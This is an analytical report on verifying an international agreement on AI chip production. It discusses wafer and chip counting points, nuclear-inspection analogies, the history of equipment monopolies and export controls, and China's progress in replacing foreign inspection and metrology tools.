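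A vendor's word may not settle a dispute, even with a friendly government. In June 2026, according to DutchNews, the US commerce secretary told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The US government published no evidence, and ASML had no obvious way to prove that the machine wasn't there. EUV scanners are among the largest and rarest machines in the industry, so a similar dispute over inspection tools would be much harder to resolve.

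### Other places to count

Inspectors could instead count at the scanners, at packaging plants, at the memory makers, or after the chips leave the factory.

| Where inspectors count | What they count | Does every new AI chip pass? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer inspection tools | Scans | No, factories sample | Sampling rate can change without notice |
| Mask inspection tools | Designs | The masks do, if the shop declares them | No information on quantity |
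| Lithography scanners | Exposures | Yes, many times | Yield, and hidden scanners |
| Packaging plants | Finished packages | Nearly all | Undeclared plants, and stockpiles of unpackaged chips |
| Memory makers | HBM stacks | Only chips that use HBM | Chips with other kinds of memory |
| After the factory | Finished chips | Yes, if they come from declared plants | Chips already in circulation |

Scanners are better than inspection tools for counting wafers. Every wafer goes through them dozens of times, and to convert exposures into wafers the inspector needs only the number of exposures per wafer, which is part of the process design and changes much less than inspection sampling does. But scanners share most of the weaknesses described above, because the factory owns them and their logs.

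Packaging is closer than wafer fabrication to what an agreement would limit, because it produces AI chips rather than wafers that might become AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips, and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield. This concentration would help verify production of Nvidia's chips but not Huawei's, because China has its own packaging plants.

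Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a simple upper limit on chip production. If a chip model uses eight stacks, a million stacks can't make more than 125,000 chips. Only three companies outside China make HBM in quantity. But about half of Huawei's 2026 output uses a slower kind of memory, so an HBM count would miss those chips.

Counting finished chips is the most direct method, and several proposals concentrate on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes monitoring large-scale computing through security features on the chips and separate devices installed around them. Unlike factory records, these methods can also show what a chip is doing, but they are difficult to apply to chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another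 1.1 million were in China, and an unknown share of the rest had no known owner. Factory checks don't help find those chips, but they could keep the number of untracked chips from growing.

To verify an agreement limiting AI chips, inspectors would probably do best to start with packaging and finished chips, and to use scanner records to look for wafers that went missing between lithography and packaging. Inspection tools would be a supplementary source. They would still have some value, because a factory hiding wafers would have to falsify its scanner logs, wafer purchase records, test results and inspection logs consistently, which is harder than falsifying one set of records.

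### What nuclear inspectors do differently

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is the model for many of these proposals. The agency relies heavily on its own equipment, including more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to an IAEA passage quoted in the draft treaty. Inspectors also take independent measurements to check operators' accounts of their nuclear material.

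A scheme that relied on KLA's logs would lack this independence, because the instrument would belong to the suspected party and its maker would come from the rival's side. A scheme closer to the nuclear example would have inspectors install their own instruments. Those used for counting could be very simple. Advanced factories mark each wafer with an identifying code, so a sealed camera at a point every wafer must pass would count them better than an inspection tool that examines one in twenty. Inspectors might also want their own electron microscope, to check that the lines on a few random wafers are as wide as the factory declared. These are inferences too, since none of the proposals describes factories in this much detail.

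Nuclear inspectors also have an easier accounting problem than chip inspectors would. They can compare the material that enters a plant with what leaves and what remains. Chip inspectors could likewise compare the blank wafers that enter a factory with the finished, scrapped and unfinished ones. But chip factories routinely scrap wafers and run many test wafers, so even an honest factory's accounts would have plenty of gaps, and a dishonest one could hide a few hundred wafers in them.

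Monitoring factory exits is less useful for chips than it was for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the exits of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray them. A standard box of 25 wafers, at 29 good chips per wafer, holds about 725 AI chips and fits in the boot of a car. The proposed AI treaty accepts that it is hard to tell what a chip does from the outside, but argues that the IAEA's experience shows inspectors can follow many different components through a supply chain, partly by giving operators guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect. New chip factories could leave space and connections for inspectors' cameras. Existing ones would need alterations, and operators who run their factories day and night would resist any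 that stopped production.

### Denying tools and monitoring them

The better export restrictions keep American tools out of Chinese factories, the less a future inspectorate could learn about those factories from American toolmakers. When KLA left China's advanced factories in October 2022, it lost regular access to the machines already there. If SMIC replaces those machines with Chinese ones, foreign toolmakers will have no sales or service records for the new machines and no engineers on site.

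Restricting equipment sales doesn't always conflict with verifying chip production. In August 2026 Barnett argued that new chips are easier to track while chipmaking is concentrated, because inspectors would have fewer factories to watch. On this view, refusing to sell equipment to a country with no advanced factory helps verification, since there will be no advanced production there to verify. The conflict arises in a country like China, which already has advanced factories and will keep them running whether or not foreign companies supply them.

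Barnett argues that governments should, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment spread only to "jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime". The paper discusses chipmaking equipment in general, so applying the rule specifically to inspection tools is an extension. The rule is appealing because it would give countries a reason to accept inspections. The draft treaty uses a similar incentive, since members could buy equipment with the council's approval, while sales to non-members would normally be refused.

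It is hard to judge who is likely to comply with a regime that doesn't exist. American officials would probably say that China is unlikely to, in which case the rule would change nothing, because they already restrict its access to the tools. A promise to comply would be weak evidence, as the assurances from SiEn and Pensun showed. Barnett recognises that major powers may refuse intrusive inspections, but cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

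Governments could get better evidence by asking for some access now. They might, for example, let KLA resume service at a SMIC factory if SMIC allowed independent counting of its wafers. No published proposal seems to suggest this exchange. It would test China's willingness to allow access at one site, and SMIC would benefit because better inspection would help it introduce its next process. But KLA's machines last for decades and would be hard to take back, so if China later ended the wafer counts, it would keep whatever tools and skills it had gained.

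The exchange would also have to limit the right quantity. If it capped wafers, KLA's help could raise SMIC's yield from 20% to 40%, doubling AI chip output without exceeding the cap. If it capped chips, better yield would only reduce the wafers needed for the same output, but inspectors would need test or packaging records as well as a wafer count.

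## How long earlier equipment monopolies and supply cut-offs lasted

Refusing to sell a tool, or withdrawing the engineers who maintain it, works only while the target has no adequate substitute. Nobody can know in advance how long that will be for KLA's or Lasertec's tools, but the table lists six earlier cases of companies or countries in similar positions. In the first three, competitors took over the market without any embargo, and in the last three, governments used the position as leverage.

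| Who held the position | What changed | How long it lasted | What the leverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in lithography | Nikon and Canon sold better machines | Until the mid-1980s | Helped the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc |
| Nikon and Canon in lithography | ASML's newer designs | About 17 years, to 2002 or so | Japan never used it on its own |
| KLA in mask inspection | EUV masks needed a new kind of tool | Four decades, until Lasertec's tool of 2019 | No government used it separately |
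| Western suppliers of chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc | The Cold War ended | 1949 to 1994 | Soviet-bloc factories stayed years behind |
| Japanese suppliers of chip chemicals to South Korea | The two governments made up | July 2019 to March 2023 | Delays, but no halt in chip production |
| American toolmakers to Fujian Jinhua | Little so far | Since October 2018 | Stopped a new memory maker before mass production |

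### Lithography changed hands twice

American companies led lithography until the mid-1980s. Perkin-Elmer's machines dominated the 1970s. In 1978, GCA introduced the stepper, which exposes a wafer one patch at a time, as today's scanners do. Nikon released its own stepper two years later and was outselling GCA by about 1985. GCA depended on Zeiss for its lenses, while Nikon made its own, and chipmakers found the Japanese machines more reliable.

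Government funding didn't restore the American lead in steppers. Around 1990, Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that got about half its budget from the US government, paid GCA to develop better ones. By most accounts the new machines were good, but chipmakers had already committed their factories to Nikon and Canon, and GCA closed in 1993.

Philips and ASM International founded ASML in the Netherlands in 1984, and ASML overtook Nikon in about 2002. Its new machines measured one wafer while exposing another, and it was quicker than Nikon to sell immersion scanners, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

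EUV then made ASML's position much stronger, after decades of development. According to *EUV mask technologies*, Hiroo Kinoshita announced the first EUV images in Japan in 1986, but most of his audience did not believe him. ASML shipped its first EUV production system 27 years later. Japanese consortia worked on EUV alongside American and European ones, but Nikon and Canon never sold a production EUV scanner. The same consortia helped Hoya, AGC and Lasertec reach their present positions in EUV masks.

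In a 1990 study that *EUV mask technologies* draws on, the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained why leading lithography companies kept losing their lead to changes that looked minor. The new machines used familiar parts but fitted them together differently. The leaders had organised their engineers around the old arrangement and were slow to notice that it no longer worked.

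The United States kept some leverage over lithography after it lost the leading company. ASML bought several American businesses, including the one that makes its EUV light source, so its scanners still depend on American technology. McGuire recounts that in 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV scanners out of China. Both times the lead in lithography changed, it passed from one member of the Western alliance to another. A Chinese company taking the lead would be very different, and neither case is an example of that.

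### How Lasertec passed KLA in EUV masks

Industry analyst Hutcheson wrote in a 2022 note, *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem*, that KLA had dominated mask inspection for four decades. He credits that lead with giving KLA its position in wafer inspection, a much bigger business.

In 2013 KLA seemed likely to keep its lead in mask inspection. In *Advanced Mask Inspection Technologies for 22 nm and Beyond*, KLA employees Yamamoto, Inderhees and Wack (2013) called inspection with EUV light "a must" for high-volume production, citing phase defects, contamination, speed, and the need to inspect through a pellicle. They presented KLA's 7xx programme as the only one of its kind and aimed to inspect each mask in two to five hours.

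Eighteen months later KLA cut its spending on the tool. "We built that tool and there is not a market for it", chief executive Rick Wallace told investors, according to *KLA-Tencor cuts back EUV investment* (2015). He explained that chipmakers buy wafer inspection tools whatever lithography they use, but this tool could only inspect EUV masks. ASML had announced an order for 15 EUV systems a couple of days earlier, but KLA's own customers would not commit.

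Hutcheson writes that KLA decided not to develop an actinic mask inspection system. That is a little unfair, since KLA had started one and made some progress. But he also reports that KLA was recommending test wafers as a more practical method while Lasertec's ACTIS tool had orders stretching into the next year.

Wallace's view of the market was reasonable in 2015. Even five years later, a survey in *EUV mask technologies* found that only 9,621 (1.7%) of the 558,834 masks ten mask shops delivered in a year were for chips of 7 nm and below, and some of those were probably DUV masks. The survey left out TSMC, the largest EUV user, so the true share was higher, but the market was still small for a company that sold mostly to other kinds of customers.

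Lasertec started this work in 2001, in a Japanese research project called MIRAI, and went through two more consortia before releasing its first resulting product, a blank inspection tool, in 2017. That tool then served as a test bed for ACTIS, a harder tool to build because it inspects patterned masks. Miyai and colleagues tried to image patterns with the blank tool and found that its optics collected light over too narrow a range of angles. Their simulations showed that a numerical aperture of 0.28, about three times as large, would give much higher contrast. Lasertec released ACTIS in 2019, 18 years after the project began.

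Lasertec's business has grown quickly since then. The Japan Times (2021) reported record bookings of ¥112.9 billion in the year to June 2021, when makers of DRAM memory placed their first orders. In the year to June 2026, Lasertec made an operating profit of ¥105 billion on sales of ¥230 billion. This 46% margin suggests that customers had no other supplier for much of what they bought.

KLA lost only one segment of the market. Most EUV mask inspection still used DUV tools up to 2024, according to *EUV mask inspection technologies with actinic tool for DRAM and logic lithography* (2024), and KLA is a leading supplier of those tools. KLA had record revenue of $12.2 billion in the year to June 2025, roughly eight times Lasertec's. It was also gaining share in mask inspection, according to the summary of its January 2026 earnings call in StatementDog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

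KLA could also return to the market with its 7xx tool. *EUV mask technologies* reports that customers expect the 7xx to be a cheaper alternative to current actinic tools and to avoid contamination from the tin in ACTIS's light source. If KLA finishes it, Lasertec will have been the sole source for far less time than KLA's four decades.

### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. It began work in 1949 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Its lists covered chipmaking equipment, and any member could veto an exception.

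Soviet agencies got around the controls by buying Western machines through front companies and copying American chips. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized American computers bound for the Soviet Union, of a kind that engineers used to design chips. East Germany spent billions of marks on its own chip industry and presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988. Japanese companies had begun mass-producing such chips about two years earlier, and East Germany made only small numbers before the state collapsed.

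Western estimates usually put Soviet chipmaking about five to ten years behind the West. It is hard to say how much of that gap CoCom export controls caused, because the planned economy was also bad at many kinds of precision manufacturing that were not embargoed. A missile needs only a few chips, so a few smuggled machines could make enough for many missiles. Smuggled tools are much less useful to an AI developer, who needs hundreds of thousands of chips. This is probably the best reason to expect similar controls to work better today.

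CoCom ended in 1994 because its members no longer saw a need for it. No rival supplier had broken its hold on the equipment. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia. With 42 members by 2022, it was slow to add new controls and sometimes couldn't add them at all, according to CSET. Few controls on chipmaking equipment remained, according to the same brief. Lam Research said that the last restriction affecting its products was lifted in 2015. American exporters applied for only seven licences to sell chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and the government approved them all. Western countries thus had most of the technical leverage over China in 2018 that they have now, and for about 25 years they chose to use little of it.

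### Japan and South Korea, 2019

On 4 July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals: photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans them; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic for displays. Exporters now needed a licence for each contract, and getting one could take 90 days, according to the French think tank IRIS (2024). Japan said South Korea had been careless with chemicals that also have military uses. Most observers saw the measure as retaliation in a dispute over compensation for Korean forced labour during the Second World War.

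Japan seemed to have very strong leverage over South Korea. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, report that Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2018. They compared trade in the three chemicals with trade that the controls didn't affect. The controls cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9% but didn't measurably reduce exports of the other two chemicals. Japanese producers sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States instead.

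The difference came partly from Japan's decisions and partly from how hard each chemical was to replace. Japan approved photoresist and polyimide exports within months but held up liquid hydrogen fluoride until November, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*. Soulbrain, a Korean supplier of hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and SK Hynix, was already building a plant to match Japanese purity. A new photoresist takes up to two years to develop, the Japanese market leader Tokyo Ohka Kogyo told reporters, according to the Taipei Times (2019). A chipmaker then has to tune its process around the new resist.

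#### What South Korea announced and what it achieved

South Korea's dependence on Japan fell, but the figures are less impressive than an official's description of it in June 2021 as "declining across the board" (Daum, *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*). Japan's share of photoresist imports fell from 88.3% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2022 (Asia Business Daily, *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*). Its share of polyimide imports fell by about ten percentage points, and its share of hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2% to 7.7%. SemiMedia (2025) gives a larger fall for photoresist, from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024. Its starting figure is higher than Makioka and Zhang's, so it probably counts a narrower range of products.

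South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan passed their 2018 value in 2020 and reached $367 million in 2021 because the country was making more chips, according to Asia Business Daily.

Import shares can also mislead. Japan's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports was 32% in both 2018 and 2019, although the value of imports from Japan fell by 45.7% in 2019, because imports from other countries fell as well. The break is clearer in tonnage. Imports from Japan fell from 19,835 tons in 2019 to 4,942 in 2020, according to ETNews. Imports from China, Taiwan and the United States fell too, so Korean production probably replaced much of the lost supply.

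South Korea probably depends on Japan for photoresist more than the falling share suggests. Makioka and Zhang found that buyers moved some of their orders to Belgium, where a Japanese company is a partner in a plant that makes EUV resist, and that Japanese companies increased production inside South Korea. Chemicals made in these plants are outside Japan's customs controls but still depend on Japanese companies' knowledge.

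Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, and South Korea withdrew its complaint to the World Trade Organization, according to Asia Business Daily. That month South Korea also announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers, which was close to what Japan wanted. But this came nearly four years after the restrictions began, under a new president who wanted better relations anyway, so the restrictions probably contributed little to it. Because of the restrictions, Japan lost most of its hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea, which in 2021 were worth about a fifth of their 2018 value.

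Japan still had more than 70% of the world photoresist market and 95% of the market for high-end EUV resist at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). The article covers rumoured Japanese curbs on photoresist sales to China.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that started in 2016, planned to make DRAM with technology from UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Micron, the American memory maker, sued both companies in 2017, alleging that they had stolen its designs. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. SemiMedia's *The United States imposed an emergency ban on the Fujian Jinhua* (2018) reports that the department said Jinhua was close to a large increase in output, which would threaten the US military's long-term supply of memory.

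UMC suspended its work on the project within days of the cut-off. Three months later, according to TechPowerUp, the Financial Times reported that Jinhua couldn't import the parts and tools it needed for production. McGuire writes that Jinhua nearly went out of business.

Jinhua still exists. It settled with Micron in 2023, and an American judge acquitted it of economic espionage in 2024, but neither result made up for the years it lost. Sinolytics' *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* reports that Jinhua has made little progress because of sanctions and intellectual property disputes. It may sell small quantities of older kinds of memory. According to Liu's *Founded in 2016, CXMT is widely regarded as China's only domestic DRAM* (2026), the industry in May 2026 widely regarded another company, CXMT, as the only Chinese DRAM maker to have reached mass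 production.

CXMT is a useful comparison for Jinhua because it started in the same country and year, with the same kind of state support, but kept buying American tools. The comparison is imperfect because Jinhua also lost its technology partner, and CXMT had a legal source of designs in patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Still, Jinhua is probably the clearest case of an equipment cut-off stopping a chipmaker, and the United States did it without formal help from Japan or the Netherlands.

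The 2018 cut-off of American equipment and support stopped Jinhua because the company had no finished process and few working lines. YMTC lost American support four years later, but its factory was already running and it kept growing. Factories need inspection tools most when they are new, and a new factory can't make any chips if one essential class of machine never arrives. Controls on tools will therefore probably do the most damage to factories that haven't opened yet.

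### What made some positions last

A change of technology is the most obvious danger to a leader, but it doesn't always bring new leaders. Steppers hurt the American companies, and EUV masks created an opportunity for Lasertec. *EUV mask technologies* studies seven suppliers that moved from DUV to EUV masks, and five of them, including KLA, Lasertec and Zeiss, were already in the DUV mask business. KLA kept much of the EUV work by improving its DUV tools, so customers didn't have to buy a new machine.

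The histories in the same paper also give a rough idea of how long a challenger needs. IMS of Austria and NuFlare of Japan make mask writers, which use hundreds of thousands of electron beams to draw the pattern on a mask.

| Company | Product | Work began | Ready for production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiss | Review of EUV mask defects | 2011 | 2016 | 5 |
| NuFlare | Multi-beam mask writer | 2008 | 2019 | 11 |
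| AGC | EUV blanks | 2003 | 2017 | 14 |
| Lasertec | Actinic blank inspection | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| IMS | Multi-beam mask writer | 1999 | 2016 | 17 |
| Hoya | EUV blanks | 2000 | 2020 | 20 |

Zeiss was quickest, and it already knew how to make EUV mirrors. The median is 15 years.

State funding appears in nearly every case, including the failures, so it can't explain why some programmes succeeded and others failed. East Germany and Sematech both paid for chips or machines that almost nobody bought. The successful Japanese and European programmes paid companies to develop products with the chipmakers that would use them. IMS, for instance, sent early machines to Intel and TSMC in 2014, two years before its first production model.

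Export controls can change how much of the market is left for a challenger. KLA left Lasertec a market it considered too small, but an embargo can leave a large one by barring the leader from serving it. KLA's billions of dollars a year from China suggest how large. When Japan made its supply of hydrogen fluoride unreliable, Soulbrain had two of the world's largest memory makers as customers. A control that covers only the most sensitive tools may therefore last longer than a broad one, since Chinese toolmakers would still have to compete with KLA for sales to ordinary factories. The broad control would do more harm in its first few years.

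Unwritten knowledge explains most of the difference between the two chemicals in South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride is a simple molecule, and the hard part is purifying it. Photoresist is a mixture that a supplier develops with its customer over years. Inspection tools look more like photoresist, because KLA's engineers have to tune them for each layer of each product. As with photoresist, the supplier's staff also learn from every customer, so a Chinese toolmaker with only Chinese customers would learn more slowly.

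A challenger under embargo also loses access to other suppliers. AGC says it needed advanced metrology tools to improve its blanks, and it got them by joining American and Japanese consortia. Lasertec developed its mirrors with Nikon. A Chinese company would have to find such partners at home or manage without them. Unlike the Soviet bloc, China has large chipmakers that badly need the tools, and they could do for a Chinese toolmaker what Intel and TSMC did for IMS.

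### How far six cases support a forecast

These famous cases include too many suppliers that lost their position, because few people write about a supplier that quietly kept its lead for 30 years. *EUV mask technologies* has the opposite bias, because it covers seven companies chosen for their success. It mentions that many companies other than AGC and Hoya tried and failed to make good enough EUV blanks.

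If the next challenger comes from the same population as the six in the table of development times, there is about a 71% chance that it will need between 5 and 20 years, the shortest and longest times in the table. The chance that a new case falls between the lowest and highest of n earlier ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 5/7 for six cases. A range of 5 to 20 years is too wide to plan an export policy around, and the assumption behind the estimate is doubtful.

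A Chinese company might take longer than the earlier companies did, because it can't join the consortia and can't easily buy the mirrors or lasers. But it might also take less time. The EUV companies had little reason to hurry while the scanners were late, and they had to invent their products, whereas a Chinese company can take apart a machine that already works. NuFlare began work on a multi-beam writer nine years after IMS but had one ready only three years after IMS did. A substitute worse than KLA's tool could also be good enough for the chips SMIC makes.

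McGuire quotes ASML's chief executive as expecting China to need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. That is close to the median in the table, but the estimate is for EUV scanners, the hardest machines in the industry to build. Most inspection tools for DUV factories should take less time to match.

How long these monopolies lasted also depended on commercial decisions that an embargo changes. KLA showed its 7xx programme in 2013, and customers were still waiting for the tool in 2024, mainly because KLA didn't think it would be profitable. Profit matters less to a Chinese toolmaker under an embargo, because its customers have to buy whatever it can make and its government will cover the losses. KLA's lead in China would therefore probably be shorter under an embargo than the leads that lasted for decades without one.

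## How far China has replaced foreign inspection tools

Chinese companies now sell almost every type of tool that inspects or measures wafers. They have made the most progress in measuring films and shapes. They are furthest behind in optical tools for inspecting patterned wafers. KLA is strongest in these tools, and a DUV factory needs them most.

Chinese toolmakers' accounts often name the most advanced chip generation that a tool has reached. That can mean the company has delivered the tool, engineers are partway through the months of work needed to prove it on the production line, or the customer has accepted it. Acceptance on a 7 nm line is good evidence that the tool does at least one job there, but the job could be an easy one, with a KLA tool handling the hard layers.

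### The main Chinese suppliers

Skyverse (中科飞测), based in Shenzhen, is the largest listed Chinese specialist in inspection and metrology tools. According to its *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), its revenue was 2.05 billion yuan (about $285 million) in 2025, 2.3 times as much as in 2023. It sells optical tools for inspecting bare and patterned wafers and for measuring films, shapes and overlay. In 2025 it added electron-beam and X-ray tools, including one for detecting gaps in the vertical copper connections of stacked memory.

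Skyverse doesn't say which chip generations its tools have reached. The broker note *中科飞测：2025年营收兑现高增* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at 1.36 billion yuan from inspection tools and 0.62 billion from metrology tools. Skyverse began selling dark-field inspection tools, which collect scattered light as KLA's Puma does, in batches in 2025. The broker expects a future breakthrough in bright-field tools, which form an image from reflected light and are better at finding faint flaws in dense patterns. In the first half of 2026, Skyverse's revenue grew by 34%, but the company lost 127 million yuan and spent 41% of its revenue on research (中科飞测, 2026).

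Jingce, in Wuhan, gives much more detail about nodes in 精测电子's *2026年半年度报告* (2026) (精测电子 is its Chinese name). It still earns more from testing display panels than from chips, which brought in 644 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Its progress varies by type of tool:

- **Films, shapes and electron-beam defect review:** customers have accepted some of these tools on 7 nm lines.
- **Line width (CD-SEM):** Jingce has delivered a tool to a line somewhere between 10 and 19 nm.
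- **Bright-field inspection:** a customer has accepted a tool at 28 nm, and Jingce has delivered tools for 14 nm.
- **Bare-wafer inspection:** Jingce has finished developing a tool for 28 nm.

More than 70% of Jingce's new chip-related orders are for lines more advanced than 28 nm. Its chip orders in hand were worth 3.6 billion yuan, nearly three years of sales at the current rate. Customers evidently want the tools, but Jingce is taking a long time to build them and get them accepted.

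Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company, specialises in electron-beam tools and also writes chip design software. Laoyaoba, a Chinese chip-industry news site, describes the company's electron-beam inspection tools as its more mature products and reports the company's claim that its newest defect review microscope suits advanced Chinese production lines. The company's high-voltage microscope was still in customer trials in July 2026, when it was applying to raise 2.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange, according to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026).

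SiCarrier, founded in Shenzhen in 2022, may already be bigger than any of them. It makes many kinds of chipmaking equipment and has state backing and links to Huawei. According to TrendForce, SiCarrier's technology chief also sits on SMIC's board. In *China Analysis* (2025), TechInsights reported that leading Chinese factories had already bought some of SiCarrier's inspection and metrology tools. According to a Chinese press report cited by TrendForce, unnamed sources expected the company's revenue, excluding lithography, to be 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 and 7.5 billion in 2026. SiCarrier was raising money at the time, which gave its backers an incentive to forecast high revenue.

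RSIC, an older and smaller company in Shanghai, makes optical tools that measure films and shapes. It is not listed on a stock exchange, and its shareholders include AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines.

| Company | Main inspection and metrology tools | Most advanced node reported | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyverse | Optical inspection, films, shapes, overlay | Not disclosed | 2.05 billion yuan in 2025; 0.94 billion in first half of 2026 |
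| Jingce | Films, shapes, electron-beam review, line width, optical inspection | 7 nm accepted for films, shapes and review; 28 nm accepted and 14 nm delivered for bright-field inspection | 0.64 billion yuan from chip tools in first half of 2026 |
| Dongfang Jingyuan | Electron-beam inspection and review | "Advanced" Chinese lines, by its own account | Listing application under review |
| SiCarrier | Several kinds, within a wider range of equipment | Not disclosed | 4.5 billion yuan expected in 2025, all tools except lithography |
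| RSIC | Films and shapes | Not disclosed | Unlisted |

Skyverse and Jingce, the two biggest publicly traded Chinese suppliers, list no tools for inspecting masks, although smaller Chinese companies make some for older masks. Mask defect inspection is one of the largest segments of the market. Skyverse, citing the research firm VLSI, puts it at $1.8 billion worldwide in 2024, about an eighth of all spending on inspection and metrology.

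### The domestic share, and why the figures disagree

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calculates that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of China's chipmaking equipment in 2023, and also quotes the research firm Bernstein's figure of 15%. The House Select Committee on the CCP puts the share at 14%, up from 6% in 2020.

CSIS and the committee agree that Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market that year. If those companies sold almost everything at home, CSIS's 9.6% implies that China bought a third of the world's equipment (3.2/9.6), while the committee's 14% implies that it bought only 23% (3.2/14). One of the two figures probably leaves out some buyers or some kinds of equipment. SEMI, the industry association, puts China at over 36% of world equipment sales in 2025, which is closer to the share implied by CSIS's figure. But the committee seems to have used the same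 method for its 6% and 14% figures, so the rise is probably real.

Other choices also affect estimates of the domestic share. CSIS notes that Naura, China's biggest toolmaker, earned about 18% of its revenue from solar and battery equipment, and that Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and the scanner maker SMEE don't publish figures. A rush to buy foreign tools lowers the domestic share even when Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly, because it enlarges the whole market. Counting only new production lines raises the share. Huatai Securities put it at 21% in the second quarter of 2025 and forecast 23% for the year, while Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) reports up to 40% in new lines.

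No equally well-known figure covers inspection and metrology alone, but company revenues allow a rough estimate. Skyverse sold 2.05 billion yuan of products in 2025, and Jingce sold roughly 1.2 billion yuan of chip tools, judging by its revenue in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Together they sold about $450 million. Skyverse cites a Yole estimate of $4.45 billion for the Chinese market in 2025, and Jingce cites a QYResearch estimate of $5.58 billion, so the two companies had 8 to 10% of the market. SiCarrier would add about three percentage points if a quarter of its expected revenue came from inspection and metrology. With the smaller companies, the Chinese share is probably between 10% and 15%, compared with about 23% for all equipment.

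This estimate fits other evidence. KLA's sales of new equipment in China, excluding service, were probably around $3 billion in the year to June 2025, more than half the market on either estimate. Minsheng Securities lists metrology, lithography and ion implantation as three areas where Chinese toolmakers lag, according to Caixin Global. Yole Group's *Metrology & Inspection Equipment 2026* (2026) still describes American, European and Japanese companies as the leaders, with China speeding up its alternatives.

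The domestic share will probably rise quickly. 吕 and 汤 (2026), analysts at Huatai, forecast that Skyverse's revenue will reach 6.5 billion yuan in 2028. QYResearch expects the Chinese market to grow about 9% a year, to about $7.3 billion by then. Skyverse would then have 12% of the market, up from 5%. If the other Chinese companies kept pace, the domestic share would be 25 to 35%. But the forecast depends on Skyverse growing by 50% in 2026, which, given its first-half results, would require 58% growth in the second half.

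### What is hardest to copy

An optical inspection tool needs a bright light source, lenses and mirrors, an image sensor, and software, all of which are difficult to make. Developing the software also takes experience with many customers.

**Light sources.** The number of photons that reach each pixel varies randomly, and the relative size of this noise is 1/√N, where N is the average number of photons per pixel. If engineers halve the pixel's width to find smaller defects, each pixel collects a quarter of the light and the relative noise doubles. Keeping the noise the same requires a source four times as bright or a scan four times as long. A more powerful lamp may not help, because the optics can only use light from a small spot. KLA avoids this problem by using a laser to heat a plasma. Jingce uses a laser-driven source in its film tools and a bright broadband source in its inspection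 tools, but doesn't name the suppliers.

The objective lens in an optical inspection tool has to collect light over a wide range of angles and focus many wavelengths at the same point, which is hard because glass bends each wavelength by a different amount. Most glass also absorbs deep ultraviolet light, so lenses for that range are made mainly from fused silica and calcium fluoride. The House committee describes a similar problem in lithography, where Chinese toolmakers lack optics as good as Zeiss's and have looked for less efficient workarounds.

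**Detectors.** The wafer moves continuously under the lens, so an ordinary camera would blur the image or collect too little light. Jingce and KLA instead use time delay integration sensors, which shift their stored charge at the same speed as the image moves across them. A sensor with 256 rows therefore collects light from each point 256 times. The sensor must also respond well to ultraviolet light and read out billions of pixels a second. Few companies other than KLA make suitable sensors, and most of those are in countries that cooperate on export controls.

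**Software and defect libraries.** China has many good image-recognition engineers, so the algorithms are probably the easiest of these to reproduce. But the algorithms also need examples of faint defects that matter and of harmless variations that look the same. Skyverse and Jingce get these examples mainly from Chinese factories, which know less about the newest processes than KLA's customers but have a lot of data on the kind of DUV manufacturing SMIC does. That may be enough to keep SMIC's existing lines running.

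Electron-beam tools need different parts, including a stable electron source, magnetic lenses and fast detectors. Jingce says it owns all the intellectual property in its line-width microscope, including the electron column. Dongfang Jingyuan has mostly worked on speed, the main weakness of electron-beam inspection. According to Laoyaoba, the company replaced step-by-step scanning with continuous scanning and is developing a tool with several beams.

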